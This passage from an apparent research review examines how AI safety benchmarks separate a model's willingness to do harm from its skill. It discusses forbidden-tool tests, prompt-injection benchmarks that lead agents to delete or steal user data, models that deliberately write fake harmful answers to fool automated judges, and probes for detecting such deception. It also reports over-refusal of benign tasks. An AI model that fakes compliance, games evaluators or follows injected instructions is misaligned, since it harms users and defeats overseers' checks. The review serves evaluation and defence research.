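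There is some evidence against this explanation. In the runs where Llama 3.1 8B eventually used the forbidden tool, it had first tried the safe one 4.3 times on average, more than most of the models. It could evidently identify the right tool, though a count of attempts doesn't establish that it supplied the right inputs. Sehwag and colleagues list a competency score meant to measure how well a model can use the tools, but their overall results table doesn't include it. Without it, readers can't check how much skill with the safe tool affected the scores.

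The safe tool also always returns an error, even when an agent uses it correctly, so the agent must either use the forbidden tool or leave the task unfinished. On average, the models tried the safe tool about three times before using the forbidden one. If the safe tool had worked, many of those runs would probably have ended harmlessly. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 79.0% is the rate at which it resorts to harm when the proper method is broken and someone keeps insisting on a result. Its rate in ordinary work could be far lower.

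Blocked tasks occur in real work, so this is still worth measuring. An agent that is safe only while everything goes smoothly is a poor choice for an important job. But the test makes it hard to stop safely, because an agent that gives up receives the next message and has to decide again. GPT-4o gave up in about half of its rounds, the highest rate of any model, and still used the forbidden tool in 46.1% of runs. It might have done much better if a person had accepted its first "I can't do this safely".

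Recognising that a tool is harmful also takes competence. An agent might use the tool because, through inattention or misunderstanding, it failed to connect the tool's name with a warning much earlier in its instructions. Sehwag and colleagues tried to rule this out by asking the models directly whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tools. The models answered no in more than 99% of scenarios. So they could recognise the prohibition when asked about it, but they may not have done so in the middle of a long task.

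The agents' explanations suggest that they often did notice the risks, since some argued that the benefits of using the tool outweighed them. This reasoning was most common in Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The most common justification overall was that the task had to get done. An automatic judge, itself Gemini 2.5 Pro, assigned these categories, and an agent's stated reason may not be what led to its choice.

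The renaming result is harder to interpret. A harmless name could make o4-mini more willing to use a tool that it still recognises as dangerous, which would be a change in propensity, or it could make the danger harder to recognise, which would be a failure of competence. The paper compares the models' scores under the harmful names with their answers about what they are allowed to do. An evaluator could distinguish the two explanations by asking the same question with the harmless names, ideally just before the agent uses the tool.

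Comparisons within one model are still more reliable than comparisons between models. When o4-mini's score rises from 15.8% to 59.3%, its general skill, task and tools are the same in both conditions, so the name must have caused nearly all of the change, whatever the mechanism. A gap between o4-mini and Llama 3.1 8B could come from differences in refusal training, reading ability, skill with the safe tool or the way each model handles long conversations.

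All the tools are simulated, and Sehwag and colleagues acknowledge that tests with real tools in a closed environment would be more realistic. A model that recognises the simulation might behave better than usual, which would make the score too low, or it might treat the harmful action as inconsequential, which would make the score too high. More capable models may also be better at spotting a test, so this error could vary with competence.

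*Stated values revealed habits*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises current propensity tests for leaving too many clues to the "correct" answer. It recommends hiding the ethical choice inside a more realistic scenario. PropensityBench gives unusually strong clues, including an explicit warning and, in the main version, an alarming tool name. These clues make it less likely that models choose harmful options because they misunderstand, but they also make the test less like everyday work, where nobody labels the dangerous option. However, a model could fail a subtler test because it didn't notice the danger.

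PropensityScore estimates what a model would choose if it had harmful capabilities, which the evaluator supplies through simulated tools. A high score therefore doesn't mean that the model is dangerous now. Qwen 3 8B, a small model, scored 75.2% but might be unable to carry out most of the attacks that the tools represent. The score can be used to forecast harm only when combined with a separate measure of competence, and only if the model would make the same choices after becoming more capable.

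### A band for propensity

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues hold competence constant in a different way, by using questions so easy that any of their models should be able to answer them correctly. Wrong answers then mostly reflect a tendency. The researchers estimate the strength of that tendency as a latent variable, a quantity they can't observe directly and must infer from a pattern of answers.

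One of the paper's examples concerns risk aversion. A model chooses between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. These are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average, so the second is the correct choice. A reckless model chooses the chance of $500 and an overly cautious one takes the $10, and both are wrong even though they can do the arithmetic.

The first section gave the basic formulas, a single rising S-curve for competence and a band between two S-curves for propensity. The full version of the band formula also adjusts the curve for the width of the band:

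$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{\sigma\big(a'(\theta-b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a'(b_u-\theta)\big)}{\sigma(a'r)^2}$$

$$r=\frac{b_u-b_l}{2}, \qquad a'=a+e^{1/r}-1$$

As before, $\theta$ is the strength of the tendency, $b_l$ and $b_u$ are the limits of the band, $a$ is the basic slope and $\sigma$ is the S-curve. The half-width of the band is $r$. Dividing by $\sigma(a'r)^2$ makes the chance of success exactly 1 in the middle of the band.

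The adjusted slope $a'$ makes the sides steeper when the band is narrow. With a basic slope of 1, this always keeps the chance of success at the band's limits between 0.50 and 0.57, close to the 0.5 that the ordinary curve gives when ability equals difficulty. Without the adjustment, the chance at the limits of a narrow band would be well away from 0.5.

Suppose the band for the gambling question runs from −3 to 1, and the basic slope is 1. Then $r = 2$, $a' = e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$, and the denominator is about 0.93.

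| Risk aversion ($\theta$) | First S-curve | Second S-curve | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (middle of the band) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| 1 (upper limit) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

The curve is symmetrical, so a model at −3 also has a 0.54 chance of success and one at −4 has a 0.17 chance. The contrast with competence is clearest between 1 and 2. Raising a model's risk aversion from 1 to 2 lowers its chance of success from 0.54 to 0.17, whereas the same increase in ability raises its chance from 0.50 to 0.73 on a question of difficulty 1 with the same slope.

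Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote about 250 multiple-choice questions to measure each tendency. They had GPT-4.1 set the band for each question, using a written scale from −3 to 3. They then took the value of $\theta$ that made the tested model's pattern of right and wrong answers most likely.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested twelve models, each with no special instruction and with seven instructions ranging from a strong bias in one direction to a strong bias in the other. In most cases, the measured tendency closely followed the instruction. This is a useful check because each model's underlying skill stays roughly the same while its tendency changes. Llama 3.2 was an exception that shows how hard it can be to separate tendency from skill. It never became inclined to answer beyond its knowledge, even when instructed to, and the researchers could not tell whether it was resisting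 the instruction or unable to follow it.

The same framework could describe PropensityBench. An agent can't be too reluctant to use a forbidden tool, so the band would have only an upper limit on willingness to do harm, and the formula would reduce to a single falling S-curve. More pressure would lower that limit, because less willing agents would then fail too. Evaluators could place scenarios on a common scale of temptation and compare models that had faced different scenarios. They would need separate runs at each level of pressure, since an agent in PropensityBench carries its whole history from one round to the next.

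### How much propensity adds to prediction

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measured the predictive gain mentioned in the first section by training two versions of a program to predict which questions each model would answer correctly. One version used only the capabilities each question required, and the other also used the propensity bands. They compared the versions by AUROC, the chance that the program ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

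In one test, half the questions had no answer in the accompanying passage. The average AUROC for models with no added bias rose from 0.673 to 0.689 when the program also used a model's tendency to answer beyond its knowledge. Adding the three other tendencies raised it only to 0.693. This was a favourable test, because a model that always answers is bound to fail the questions that have no answer.

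The more demanding test used six existing benchmarks, including law school admission questions and civil service exams, that were not designed around these tendencies. When the program made predictions for a benchmark it had not seen, adding propensities raised the AUROC by an average of 0.019 (p = 0.0068) and improved predictions for ten of the twelve models. When it had already seen other questions from the same benchmarks, the gain was only 0.0015, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38).

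With a gain of 0.019, the program ranks only about two more pairs correctly out of every hundred. The low p-value also calls for some caution, because its calculation assumes that the twelve models are independent evidence. All twelve answered questions from the same six benchmarks, with the same bands, so a quirk in those bands could have improved the predictions for many models at once.

A plausible reason for the larger gain on unseen benchmarks is that, on familiar ones, the program may be able to learn which kinds of question a model gets wrong without any information about why. What it learns this way is less useful on new material, where a description of the tendency involved can help. If the same held for safety tests, propensity measures would be most valuable for predicting behaviour in situations that evaluators had not tried.

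That is still a conjecture, because none of the four traits was harmfulness, and a model has few opportunities to do harm when answering exam questions. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensities to matter more for agents, on long tasks and in social situations, but they leave those settings to future work.

### The battery of 28 traits

In October 2026, Romero and colleagues extended the method from four traits to 28, with a written scale and a set of questions for each. They took the traits from research on people and sorted them into five groups: survival, needs, personality, influence and values. Most of the traits are not directly related to harm. The most closely related are psychopathy, Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others) and need for power, which resembles the power-seeking in the EU's Code of Practice.

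Other traits can lead to harm without any wish to cause it. In one example from the cooperativeness scale, an AI anaesthetist refuses to share a patient's heart rate with the surgeon because it prefers to work independently, and the patient dies. A test for malicious choices alone could miss this kind of failure.

GPT-4o wrote all 8,376 questions in the battery. Each is meant to separate two neighbouring levels of a trait, such as 1 and 2. Romero and colleagues had GPT-5.1 work out the band for each question without seeing the intended one. It matched both limits of the intended band exactly for 30.5% of the questions and came within one level on both for 83.2%.

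An error of one level matters when a question is meant to separate two neighbouring levels, so the second figure is less reassuring than it sounds. In the gambling example, moving the upper limit from 1 to 2 would raise the predicted success of a model at level 2 from 0.17 to about 0.52. Agreement also varied by trait, with exact match rates of 62.1% for cooperativeness and only 6.2% for psychopathy, one of the traits most relevant to harm.

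Even perfect agreement would show only that two language models interpreted the written scale the same way. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth for the bands. They have not yet used the battery to estimate the propensities of any AI system, so nobody knows whether its scores would predict behaviour better than a capability test alone. It is also unclear whether similar traits, such as need for power and valuing power, are distinct in AI systems.

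The questions are multiple-choice, so the earlier objection to judging agents by questionnaires also applies here. The models in PropensityBench almost always said that the forbidden tool was off limits, but many then used it. Romero and colleagues suggest testing whether instructions that raise a model's psychopathy or Machiavellianism change its behaviour on safety tests. The forbidden-tool design, with the same model and tools throughout, could be used to test whether higher scores on these traits lead to more harmful choices.

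## Agent tests that record attempts and completions separately

Evaluators can also leave a harmful task at full difficulty and record how far the agent gets. A run can end in four ways: the agent declines at once, starts and then declines, keeps trying but fails, or completes the task. The attempt rate is the share of runs in which the agent starts the harmful task, and the completion rate is the share in which it completes the task.

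Suppose two agents each receive the same 100 harmful tasks.

| Outcome | Cautious agent | Clumsy agent |
|---|---|---|
| Declines at once | 80 | 5 |
| Starts, then declines | 8 | 5 |
| Keeps trying but fails | 2 | 80 |
| Completes the task | 10 | 10 |
| **Attempt rate** | **20%** | **95%** |
| **Completion rate** | **10%** | **10%** |

Each agent now completes 10 harmful tasks, the cautious agent out of 12 runs in which it never declines and the clumsy agent out of 90 such runs. If an upgrade let both agents complete 90% of the tasks they don't decline, and their refusals stayed the same, the cautious agent would complete about 11 tasks and the clumsy agent 81.

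The completion rate, like the harm score, is a product, $s \times q$, where $s$ is the share of runs with no refusal and $q$ is the share of those runs that succeed. Since $q$ can't exceed 1, $s$ is the highest completion rate an agent could reach through better skill alone.

If the agent starts a task and then declines, the run counts towards the attempt rate but not towards $s$. The agent may still do some damage before it refuses, and AgentHarm gives partial credit for that damage.

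### Malicious requests on websites

In SafeArena, Tur and colleagues graded runs on these four levels. The agents worked on copies of a forum, a shop, a code-hosting site and a shop's management system, with up to 30 steps per task. For two of the five models, pairs of researchers rated the runs on the 150 harmful tasks that people had written by hand. (A language model had helped to draft the other 100.)

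| Outcome, rated by people | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen-2-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Declined at once | 18.8% | 0.0% |
| Started, then declined | 45.1% | 0.7% |
| Kept trying but failed | 29.9% | 77.1% |
| Completed the task | 6.2% | 22.2% |

Qwen closely resembles the clumsy agent. It almost never refused, and only its lack of skill prevented most of the harm. Claude refused in 64% of runs, but about 70% of those refusals came after it had started. Its attempt rate is therefore 81% if late refusals count as attempts and 36% if they don't. Tur and colleagues exclude late refusals when they report that Claude attempted or completed 36.0% of harmful tasks. Attempt rates from different benchmarks are comparable only if they define an attempt the same way.

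Completion rates also depend on how runs are scored. Tur and colleagues report a completion rate for GPT-4o of 34.7% when a language model judged the runs, and 22.8% when automatic checks examined the agent's answer or the final state of the website. The language model apparently judged only the hand-written tasks, because its percentages correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 150 but not out of 250. On those tasks, GPT-4o's completion rate under the automatic checks was 20.7%, which widens the gap between the two methods from about 12 percentage points to 14.

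The automatic checks can miss harm, for example when an agent posts an abusive message somewhere other than the specified place. But the judge was GPT-4o, and it may have scored its own runs too generously. For Qwen, people found a completion rate of 22.2%, closer to the checks' 24.0% than to the judge's 27.3%. The table below therefore uses the judge only for refusals and the checks for completions, both on the hand-written tasks.

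| Model | Runs with no refusal ($s$) | Completed | Completed, as a share of runs with no refusal ($q$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.0% | 4.7% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 68.7% | 20.7% | 30% |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.0% | 14.0% | 20% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 88.6% | 12.0% | 14% |
| Qwen-2-VL-72B | 99.3% | 24.0% | 24% |

Llama completed 12% of the harmful tasks. If its success rate on the tasks it didn't refuse had matched GPT-4o's, it would have completed about 27%, which is more than GPT-4o completed.

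Tur and colleagues also ran a separate refusal analysis, in which the judge decided only whether the agent refused. The refusal rates were 57.7% for Claude, 30.2% for GPT-4o, 36.5% for GPT-4o mini, 14.0% for Llama and 0.8% for Qwen. Claude's rate is lower than the 64.0% from the four-level rating mainly because it includes the other 100 tasks, which Claude refused less often. On the hand-written tasks alone, Claude's rate in the separate analysis is 65.3%, close to the four-level result. The two methods differ more on GPT-4o mini, at 40.0% and 30.0%, so its place in the table is less certain.

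Tur and colleagues examined safe tasks that agents had failed and found that the failures were often trivial. Agents chose the wrong item on a page, overlooked products they had to scroll to, and repeated the same actions until they ran out of steps. An agent that makes such mistakes on a safe task will probably make them on a harmful one too, but they can't be relied on to prevent harm.

An experiment with shorter tasks supports this. All five models completed more of the harmful tasks when they started on a page part-way through. Llama's completion rate over all 250 tasks doubled, from 11.2% to 22.8%, while its refusal rate hardly changed (14.0% to 13.3%). Nearly all of the effect on Llama must therefore have come from making the task easier, although Tur and colleagues class the shorter version as an attack on the models' safeguards.

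### Harm during ordinary tasks

When the user's request is harmless, completing the task and doing harm are separate outcomes. An agent might close a customer's complaint properly, close it by deleting the evidence, or delete the evidence and still fail to close it. OS-Harm, a 2025 benchmark by Kuntz and colleagues for agents that operate a whole computer, therefore scores each run separately for task success and safety.

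*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of long computer tasks, checks for unsafe behaviour separately from completion. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored 0.495 overall, but Opus 4.7 was significantly more likely to bypass the user-visible interface, mainly by changing the underlying system.

A safety score should also be reported with a completion score, because an agent that makes no progress does no harm. In SEAM's tests of hidden hazards in everyday bookings, GPT-6.1-sol at high reasoning effort took the harmful action in 0.2% of runs. However, it ran out of steps in 94.7% of the hazardous tasks and 74.7% of the matched harmless versions, usually after cycling through the same few pages. Zhou and colleagues do not count its near-zero rate as evidence that it is safer than the same model at low effort, which took the harmful action in 3.6% of runs.

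### Prompt injection

A prompt injection gives the agent two competing tasks, the user's and the attacker's. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) measured whether, in each run, the agent was diverted from the user's task, whether it achieved the attacker's goal, and whether it completed the user's task. A language model judged the first, and automatic rules checked the other two.

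The agents used copies of a forum and a code-hosting site. The attacker could post only where an ordinary user of the site could. The attacker's goals included deleting the user's project and taking over an account. The results below cover 84 tests per model, each with some defence against injection.

| Model | Diverted | Attacker's goal achieved | Achieved, as a share of diversions | User's task completed |
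|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 85.7% | 16.7% | 19% | 70.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.2% | 2.4% | 5% | 59.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50.0% | 3.6% | 7% | 71.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 33.3% | 2.4% | 7% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o | 22.6% | 1.2% | 5% | 70.2% |

Diversion rates can overstate how often agents attempt the attacker's goal, since an agent can abandon the user's task without doing anything useful for the attacker. Even so, the gap between diversion and completion is large. Across the set-ups in their main results, Evtimov and colleagues found diversion rates between about 17% and 86%, but the agents achieved the attacker's goal in at most 17% of tests.

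Evtimov and colleagues examined GPT-4o's actions after it encountered a prompt injection. In nearly half of the cases, its first action served the attacker. Later it sometimes returned to the user's task, but often it became confused and took steps that helped neither the attacker nor the user. Evtimov and colleagues call the resulting protection "security by incompetence".

Results on ordinary web tasks support their explanation. The agents completed only 2% to 21% of a set of harder, harmless tasks from the same two sites. The o1 agent completed the most, and it also achieved the attacker's goal most often. The user's tasks in WASP were much simpler, such as adding a comment, so the high completion rates in the table don't mean that the agents could carry out a multi-step attack.

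One set-up for GPT-4o mini shows how misleading the completion rate can be on its own. The model had been trained to give less weight to instructions found on web pages, and the software presented pages in a way that should have activated this defence. The agent never completed the attacker's goal, but it was diverted in 53.6% of the tests, compared with 34.5% in a set-up without the defence. It also completed only 29.8% of the users' tasks, compared with 75.0% in the set-up without the defence. The agent probably failed to complete the attacker's goal because it had become worse at tasks in general.

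A lower attempt rate doesn't guarantee a proportionate fall in harm either. Putting the developer's instructions in a different part of o1's input cut diversions from 72 tests to 49, but completed attacks fell only from 14 to 13. Most of the prevented diversions would apparently not have led to completed attacks. An evaluator who assumed that all diversions were equally dangerous would have expected completed attacks to fall by about four.

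*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) used WASP again but conservatively counted every diversion as a successful attack. Without a special defence, attacks on its agents succeeded 36.1% to 61.1% of the time on the forum and 14.6% to 29.2% on the code-hosting site. These figures should be compared with WASP's diversion rates. Comparing them with the 2025 completion rates would wrongly suggest that attacks had become far more effective. The stricter count suits the paper's purpose of testing a defence called PRUDENTIA, which prevented every diversion and therefore every completion of an attacker's goal.

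### Attempts and successes on a whole computer

*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tests injections that begin on a website and target the user's own computer. The benchmark has 864 examples, in which the attacker wants to steal files, alter or delete data, or stop the computer from working properly. Scripts check whether the attack succeeded, and a language model judges whether the agent attempted it. Liao and colleagues chose scripts because an injection could also mislead a language model judge, a weakness they see in OS-Harm.

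In the main tests, each agent started on the page that contained the injection. This removed one source of incompetence, since GPT-4o had often failed to find the page in early trials. An attack counted as a success if it worked in at least one of three runs, so these success rates are higher than those for a single run.

| Agent | Attempt rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 66.2% |
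| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, general version | 64.3% | 41.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer-use version | 74.4% | 31.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, general version | 59.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use version | 64.4% | 42.9% |
| Operator, with user checks ignored | 47.8% | 30.9% |
| Operator | 14.1% | 7.6% |

The computer-use version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's Operator with its checks ignored are a real example of the cautious and clumsy agents. Their success rates were almost identical, but Claude attempted the attack far more often. If both succeeded in 90% of attempts, Claude's success rate would be 67% and Operator's 43%.

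The computer-use version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted the attack more often than the other version but succeeded less often. Success rates alone would therefore suggest that it was less inclined to attempt the attack. It may have failed partly because a second model had to translate its actions into commands the test software could run, which could introduce errors.

Operator's low rates depend heavily on its safeguards. It stops to ask the user before important actions and when it suspects an injection, and Liao and colleagues counted an attack as blocked if Operator stopped at the right moment. When they simulated an inattentive user who approved everything, the attempt rate more than tripled. The lower rate therefore applies to Operator supervised by an attentive user.

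The gap between attempts and successes also varied with the attacker's goal. On the forum, GPT-4o attempted to steal files in 88.3% of cases and never succeeded. It attempted to alter or delete data there in 95.2% of cases and succeeded in 90.5%. Deleting a file can take one command, whereas stealing one requires finding it, copying its contents and sending them somewhere. GPT-4o attempted both at similar rates, so it never stole a file because it lacked the skill.

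Liao and colleagues then took the 50 examples where attacks had worked best and made the agents start from the beginning, as they would in real use. They included newer models, up to Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), and read the runs to see where each one ended.

| Agent | Never reached the injection | Reached it but did not follow it | Tried and failed | Completed the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15 | 3 | 7 | 25 |
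| Claude Opus 4 | 11 | 9 | 6 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 38 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 |

*Number of runs. There are 46 for Opus 4.5 and 50 for each of the others.*

Among runs that reached the injection, Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed it in 91% and Opus 4.5 in 89%, so their propensity was about the same. But Opus 4.5 completed the attack in 83% of all its runs, compared with 50% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The newer model completed more attacks because it rarely failed to reach the injection and almost never failed to finish an attack once it had started.

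Opus 4.6 was at least as skilled as Opus 4.5, since it reached the injection every time and completed every attack it attempted. It did less harm because it recognised the injection in half of the runs and kept to the user's task. Recognising a trick is itself a skill, so with prompt injection, more competence can also mean fewer attempted attacks. But when Opus 4.6 failed to recognise an injection, a lack of skill no longer protected the user.

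The 50 examples were unusually favourable to the attacker, so 83% and 50% aren't estimates of how often attacks succeed in general. The percentages are more useful for comparing models, though with so few runs only large differences are informative.

### Which factor moved in the personalization study

Many papers don't report attempts and completions separately, but readers can sometimes work out which of the two changed. Yildirim's study of personalized agents is a good test of this because it treats both the refusal rate and the harm score as indicators of propensity. Each model did the same AgentHarm tasks under three conditions: with no introduction from the user, with a short bio mentioning an ordinary job and hobbies, and with the same bio plus the sentence "I have a mental health condition."

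Harm scores generally fell when the user gave a bio, and often fell further with the disclosure. If refusals were the only cause, and refused runs earned no credit, the new harm score would be

$$H_{\text{new}} = H_{\text{old}} \times \frac{1-R_{\text{new}}}{1-R_{\text{old}}}$$

The table compares this prediction with the actual scores on harmful tasks and their benign versions, from no bio to the bio with the disclosure.

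| Model and tasks | Refusal rate | Actual score | Score predicted from refusals alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 3.2, harmful | 47.7% → 61.9% | 38.9% → 29.2% | 28.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, harmful | 35.2% → 43.2% | 51.8% → 45.1% | 45.4% |
| GPT 5.2, harmful | 48.9% → 59.1% | 10.1% → 8.7% | 8.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, benign | 27.8% → 46.0% | 59.5% → 44.6% | 44.5% |
| GPT 5.2, benign | 11.4% → 15.9% | 62.3% → 51.9% | 59.1% |
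| Gemini 3 Pro, harmful with attack prompt | 44.9% → 53.4% | 22.8% → 27.7% | 19.3% |

For DeepSeek 3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, the prediction is within a point of the result. Their scores on the benign twins fell by only about two points, so they seem to have kept their skill and become less willing to help with harm. Yildirim is right to read the harm score as propensity in these two cases.

With a bio, Claude Opus 4.5 became less willing to do tasks in general, not specifically harmful ones. Its refusals of harmless tasks rose by 18 points, while its harm score had little room to fall because it already refused 94.3% of harmful tasks without a bio.

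GPT 5.2's harm score alone gives a poor idea of what changed. Refusals of harmful tasks rose by about ten points, but the harm score fell by only 1.4 because the model had been achieving so little on the tasks it accepted. On the benign twins, the score fell by 10.4 points, and recorded refusals explain only about three of those points. A bio can't remove a skill, so the rest of the drop may have come from the extra text distracting the model, or from the model holding back on some tasks without explicitly refusing.

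The result for Gemini 3 Pro under an attack prompt is the strangest, because refusals and harm both rose. The model must have got further in the runs it didn't refuse, or done more before refusing in the others. Read alone, the harm score and the refusal rate would lead to opposite conclusions about whether the bio had made the model more compliant.

The disclosure itself may have contributed little to these results. After Yildirim corrected for the number of comparisons, adding the disclosure to the ordinary bio had a statistically reliable effect on harmful tasks for only two models, and only under the attack prompt. In the DeepSeek runs, for example, the ordinary bio alone accounted for about 7 points of the 10-point drop in the harm score.

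## Telling unwillingness from inability

An evaluator cannot always tell from recorded refusals whether a model was unwilling or unable to do a harmful task. An unwilling model can hand over deliberately spoiled work without refusing, and an evaluator who tests the work may blame a lack of skill. If a willing model replies that it has no way to send email, a refusal judge may count that as declining.

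Suppose two models each receive 100 harmful requests.

| What the model does | Model that spoils its work | Model that lacks a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Declines because of the harm | 20 | 20 |
| Agrees, but deliberately spoils the work | 40 | 0 |
| Says that it lacks the means | 0 | 30 |
| Tries and fails | 4 | 5 |
| Tries and succeeds | 36 | 45 |

The first model is unwilling in 60 cases and succeeds in 90% of its sincere attempts. An evaluator who tests whether the work functions will record a refusal rate of 20% and a non-refusal harm score of 45%, which would make the model look fairly willing and moderately skilled. If the evaluator instead relies on a judge that accepts the spoiled work as functional, the non-refusal harm score rises to 95% and the overall harm score to 76%, more than double the true 36%.

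With the second model, the error goes the other way. Counting the 30 statements of inability as refusals gives a refusal rate of 50% and a non-refusal harm score of 90%. Counting them as failed attempts gives 20% and 56%. The overall harm score is 45% in both cases, so the error can't be detected from it.

### Deliberately faulty answers

Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, studied models that answer a harmful request with something that looks dangerous but doesn't work. In one example, the open-weight model QwQ-32B explained how to make two chemicals, "Neuroxin-9" and "Cyanide-12", neither of which exists. (Models can also underperform deliberately in tests of dangerous capabilities, which would make any measure of competence too low.)

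To test how readily models choose this strategy, the researchers gave more than 80 of them requests from ClearHarm, a set of unambiguously harmful questions. They told each model that it could not be honest, helpful and harmless at once and had to give up one. It could give up honesty by writing a fake answer, helpfulness by refusing, or harmlessness by complying. The instructions argued for each option and gave an example. The model then reasoned in writing, named its choice and answered.

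Many models tended to fake rather than refuse. In Google's Gemini family, newer and larger models faked more. GPT-5 and Kimi K2 almost never faked. Grok 3 mini and Grok 4 tended to fake, but Grok 3 did not. With reasoning on, Alibaba's Qwen3 models faked 0% of the time at 4 billion parameters, 2.2% at 14 billion and 19.4% at 32 billion. With reasoning off, the 32-billion-parameter model faked 5.1% of the time.

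Panfilov and colleagues could not explain these differences. Across 41 models, the correlation between faking and general capability was 0.21, which could be due to chance (p = 0.18). They also found no clear effect of reasoning, type of training, or a general tendency to lie. But each of those comparisons covered ten model versions or fewer, so they could have missed a substantial effect. The correlation with lying, for example, was −0.27 over nine models, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.8 to 0.5.

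The instructions suggested faking answers and demonstrated how, so these percentages don't estimate how often models do it in ordinary safety tests. The evidence that models fake answers unprompted is mostly anecdotal. OpenAI and Anthropic have described test runs in which a model seemed to comply with an attack prompt but gave a safe answer. Other researchers have seen Claude 3 Opus pretend to accept a request while planning to be unhelpful.

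#### How automated judges scored the fakes

In a second experiment, Panfilov and colleagues instructed the models to write convincing but flawed answers to the ClearHarm questions. They removed any refusals and gave the rest to eight automated judges that evaluators use to rate harmful answers. On the scale below, 1 is the most harmful.

| Model that wrote the fakes | StrongREJECT | HarmBench | HarmScore | LlamaGuard | Average of all eight judges |
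|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.15 |

More capable models generally wrote fakes that scored higher. GPT-5 was an exception, perhaps because few of its answers were real attempts. Its StrongREJECT score varied widely between repetitions, with a standard deviation of 0.40.

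The StrongREJECT and HarmScore results are the most worrying, because both judges were designed to distinguish useful harmful answers from mere compliance. StrongREJECT used GPT-5-mini as its judge here and still rated most of the fakes as nearly perfect. LlamaGuard did best, but Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to its tendency to label harmful answers safe. Even a judge that labeled every answer safe would catch every fake, though it could not identify harmful answers.

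However, nobody tested whether the fake instructions were harmless. A model told to write a flawed recipe may write one that works, and the researchers note that current models may be better at producing harmful instructions than at falsifying them. Some of the high scores could therefore be correct.

Tests that check what an agent did are harder to fool than tests that judge its text. If an agent in AgentHarm ordered the forged passport with deliberately wrong personal details, it would lose marks under the rubric, but the evaluator would mistake its unwillingness for incompetence.

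#### Detecting fakes from inside the model

To check for deliberate errors, the researchers reused the mathematics problems that Nikolić and colleagues had written to measure the jailbreak tax. Each calculation appears in both a harmless story and a harmful one. They took the problems that a model could solve in the harmless wording and gave it the harmful wording, with an instruction to protect people by answering dishonestly. If the model then got the answer wrong, the error was very probably deliberate. This applies the benign twin comparison to single questions, and it works because each question has a known answer.

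They then tried to detect these errors with a linear probe, a simple statistical classifier that reads a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing text). They trained the probe on statements of fact that a model had presented either honestly or dishonestly, and tested it on the sums. The F1 score below, which has a maximum of 100%, combines the share of deliberate errors that the probe caught with the share of answers it flagged that were deliberate errors.

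| Model | F1, probe | F1, GPT-5 reading the model's reasoning and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.3% | 74.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 96.0% | 96.0% |

The probe worked well only on the larger models, and even there it only roughly matched GPT-5, which read what the models wrote. This is probably because these models stated their plan to deceive in their written reasoning.

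The probes flagged more than 99% of the fake ClearHarm answers from three 32B models, but less than 5% of ordinary answers to harmless questions. That comparison alone can't rule out that the probes were reacting to the harmful subject rather than to the faking. In a smaller test on Qwen3-32B, an attack made the model comply sincerely with harmful requests, and the probe classed those answers as honest. When the model was instructed to fake, the probe flagged 96% of the answers that a judge had called harmful.

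The probes also seem to detect something that affects the model's behaviour. The researchers could raise QwQ-32B's share of deliberate errors on the sums to 96% or cut it to 5% by steering the model, which means adding the probe's direction to its activations or subtracting it.

Probes need access to a model's internal activations, so for most commercial models only the developer can use them. They also failed completely on a version of Qwen3-32B that the researchers trained to give wrong answers to harmful sums, and whose written reasoning did not reflect what it was doing. When a model's written reasoning hides its intentions from a reader, a probe may therefore miss them too.

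### Stated inability and refusal

The opposite error, mistaking inability for unwillingness, is common when a model receives a task meant for an agent but has no tools. If the model replies "I can't send emails", that may be a statement of fact, a polite refusal, or both.

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, separated unwillingness from inability using AgentHarm's tasks and eight open-weight models. In the basic condition, they removed the tools and asked for a written answer. They used a language model to judge whether each answer was a refusal, then sorted the refusals by stated reason by searching for telltale phrases. They excluded answers that cited only a lack of tools or access from the refusal rate, but counted those that declined without giving any reason.

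| Model and requests | Cites harm only | Cites inability only | Cites both | Gives no reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B, harmful | 74.1% | 5.2% | 19.4% | 0.0% |
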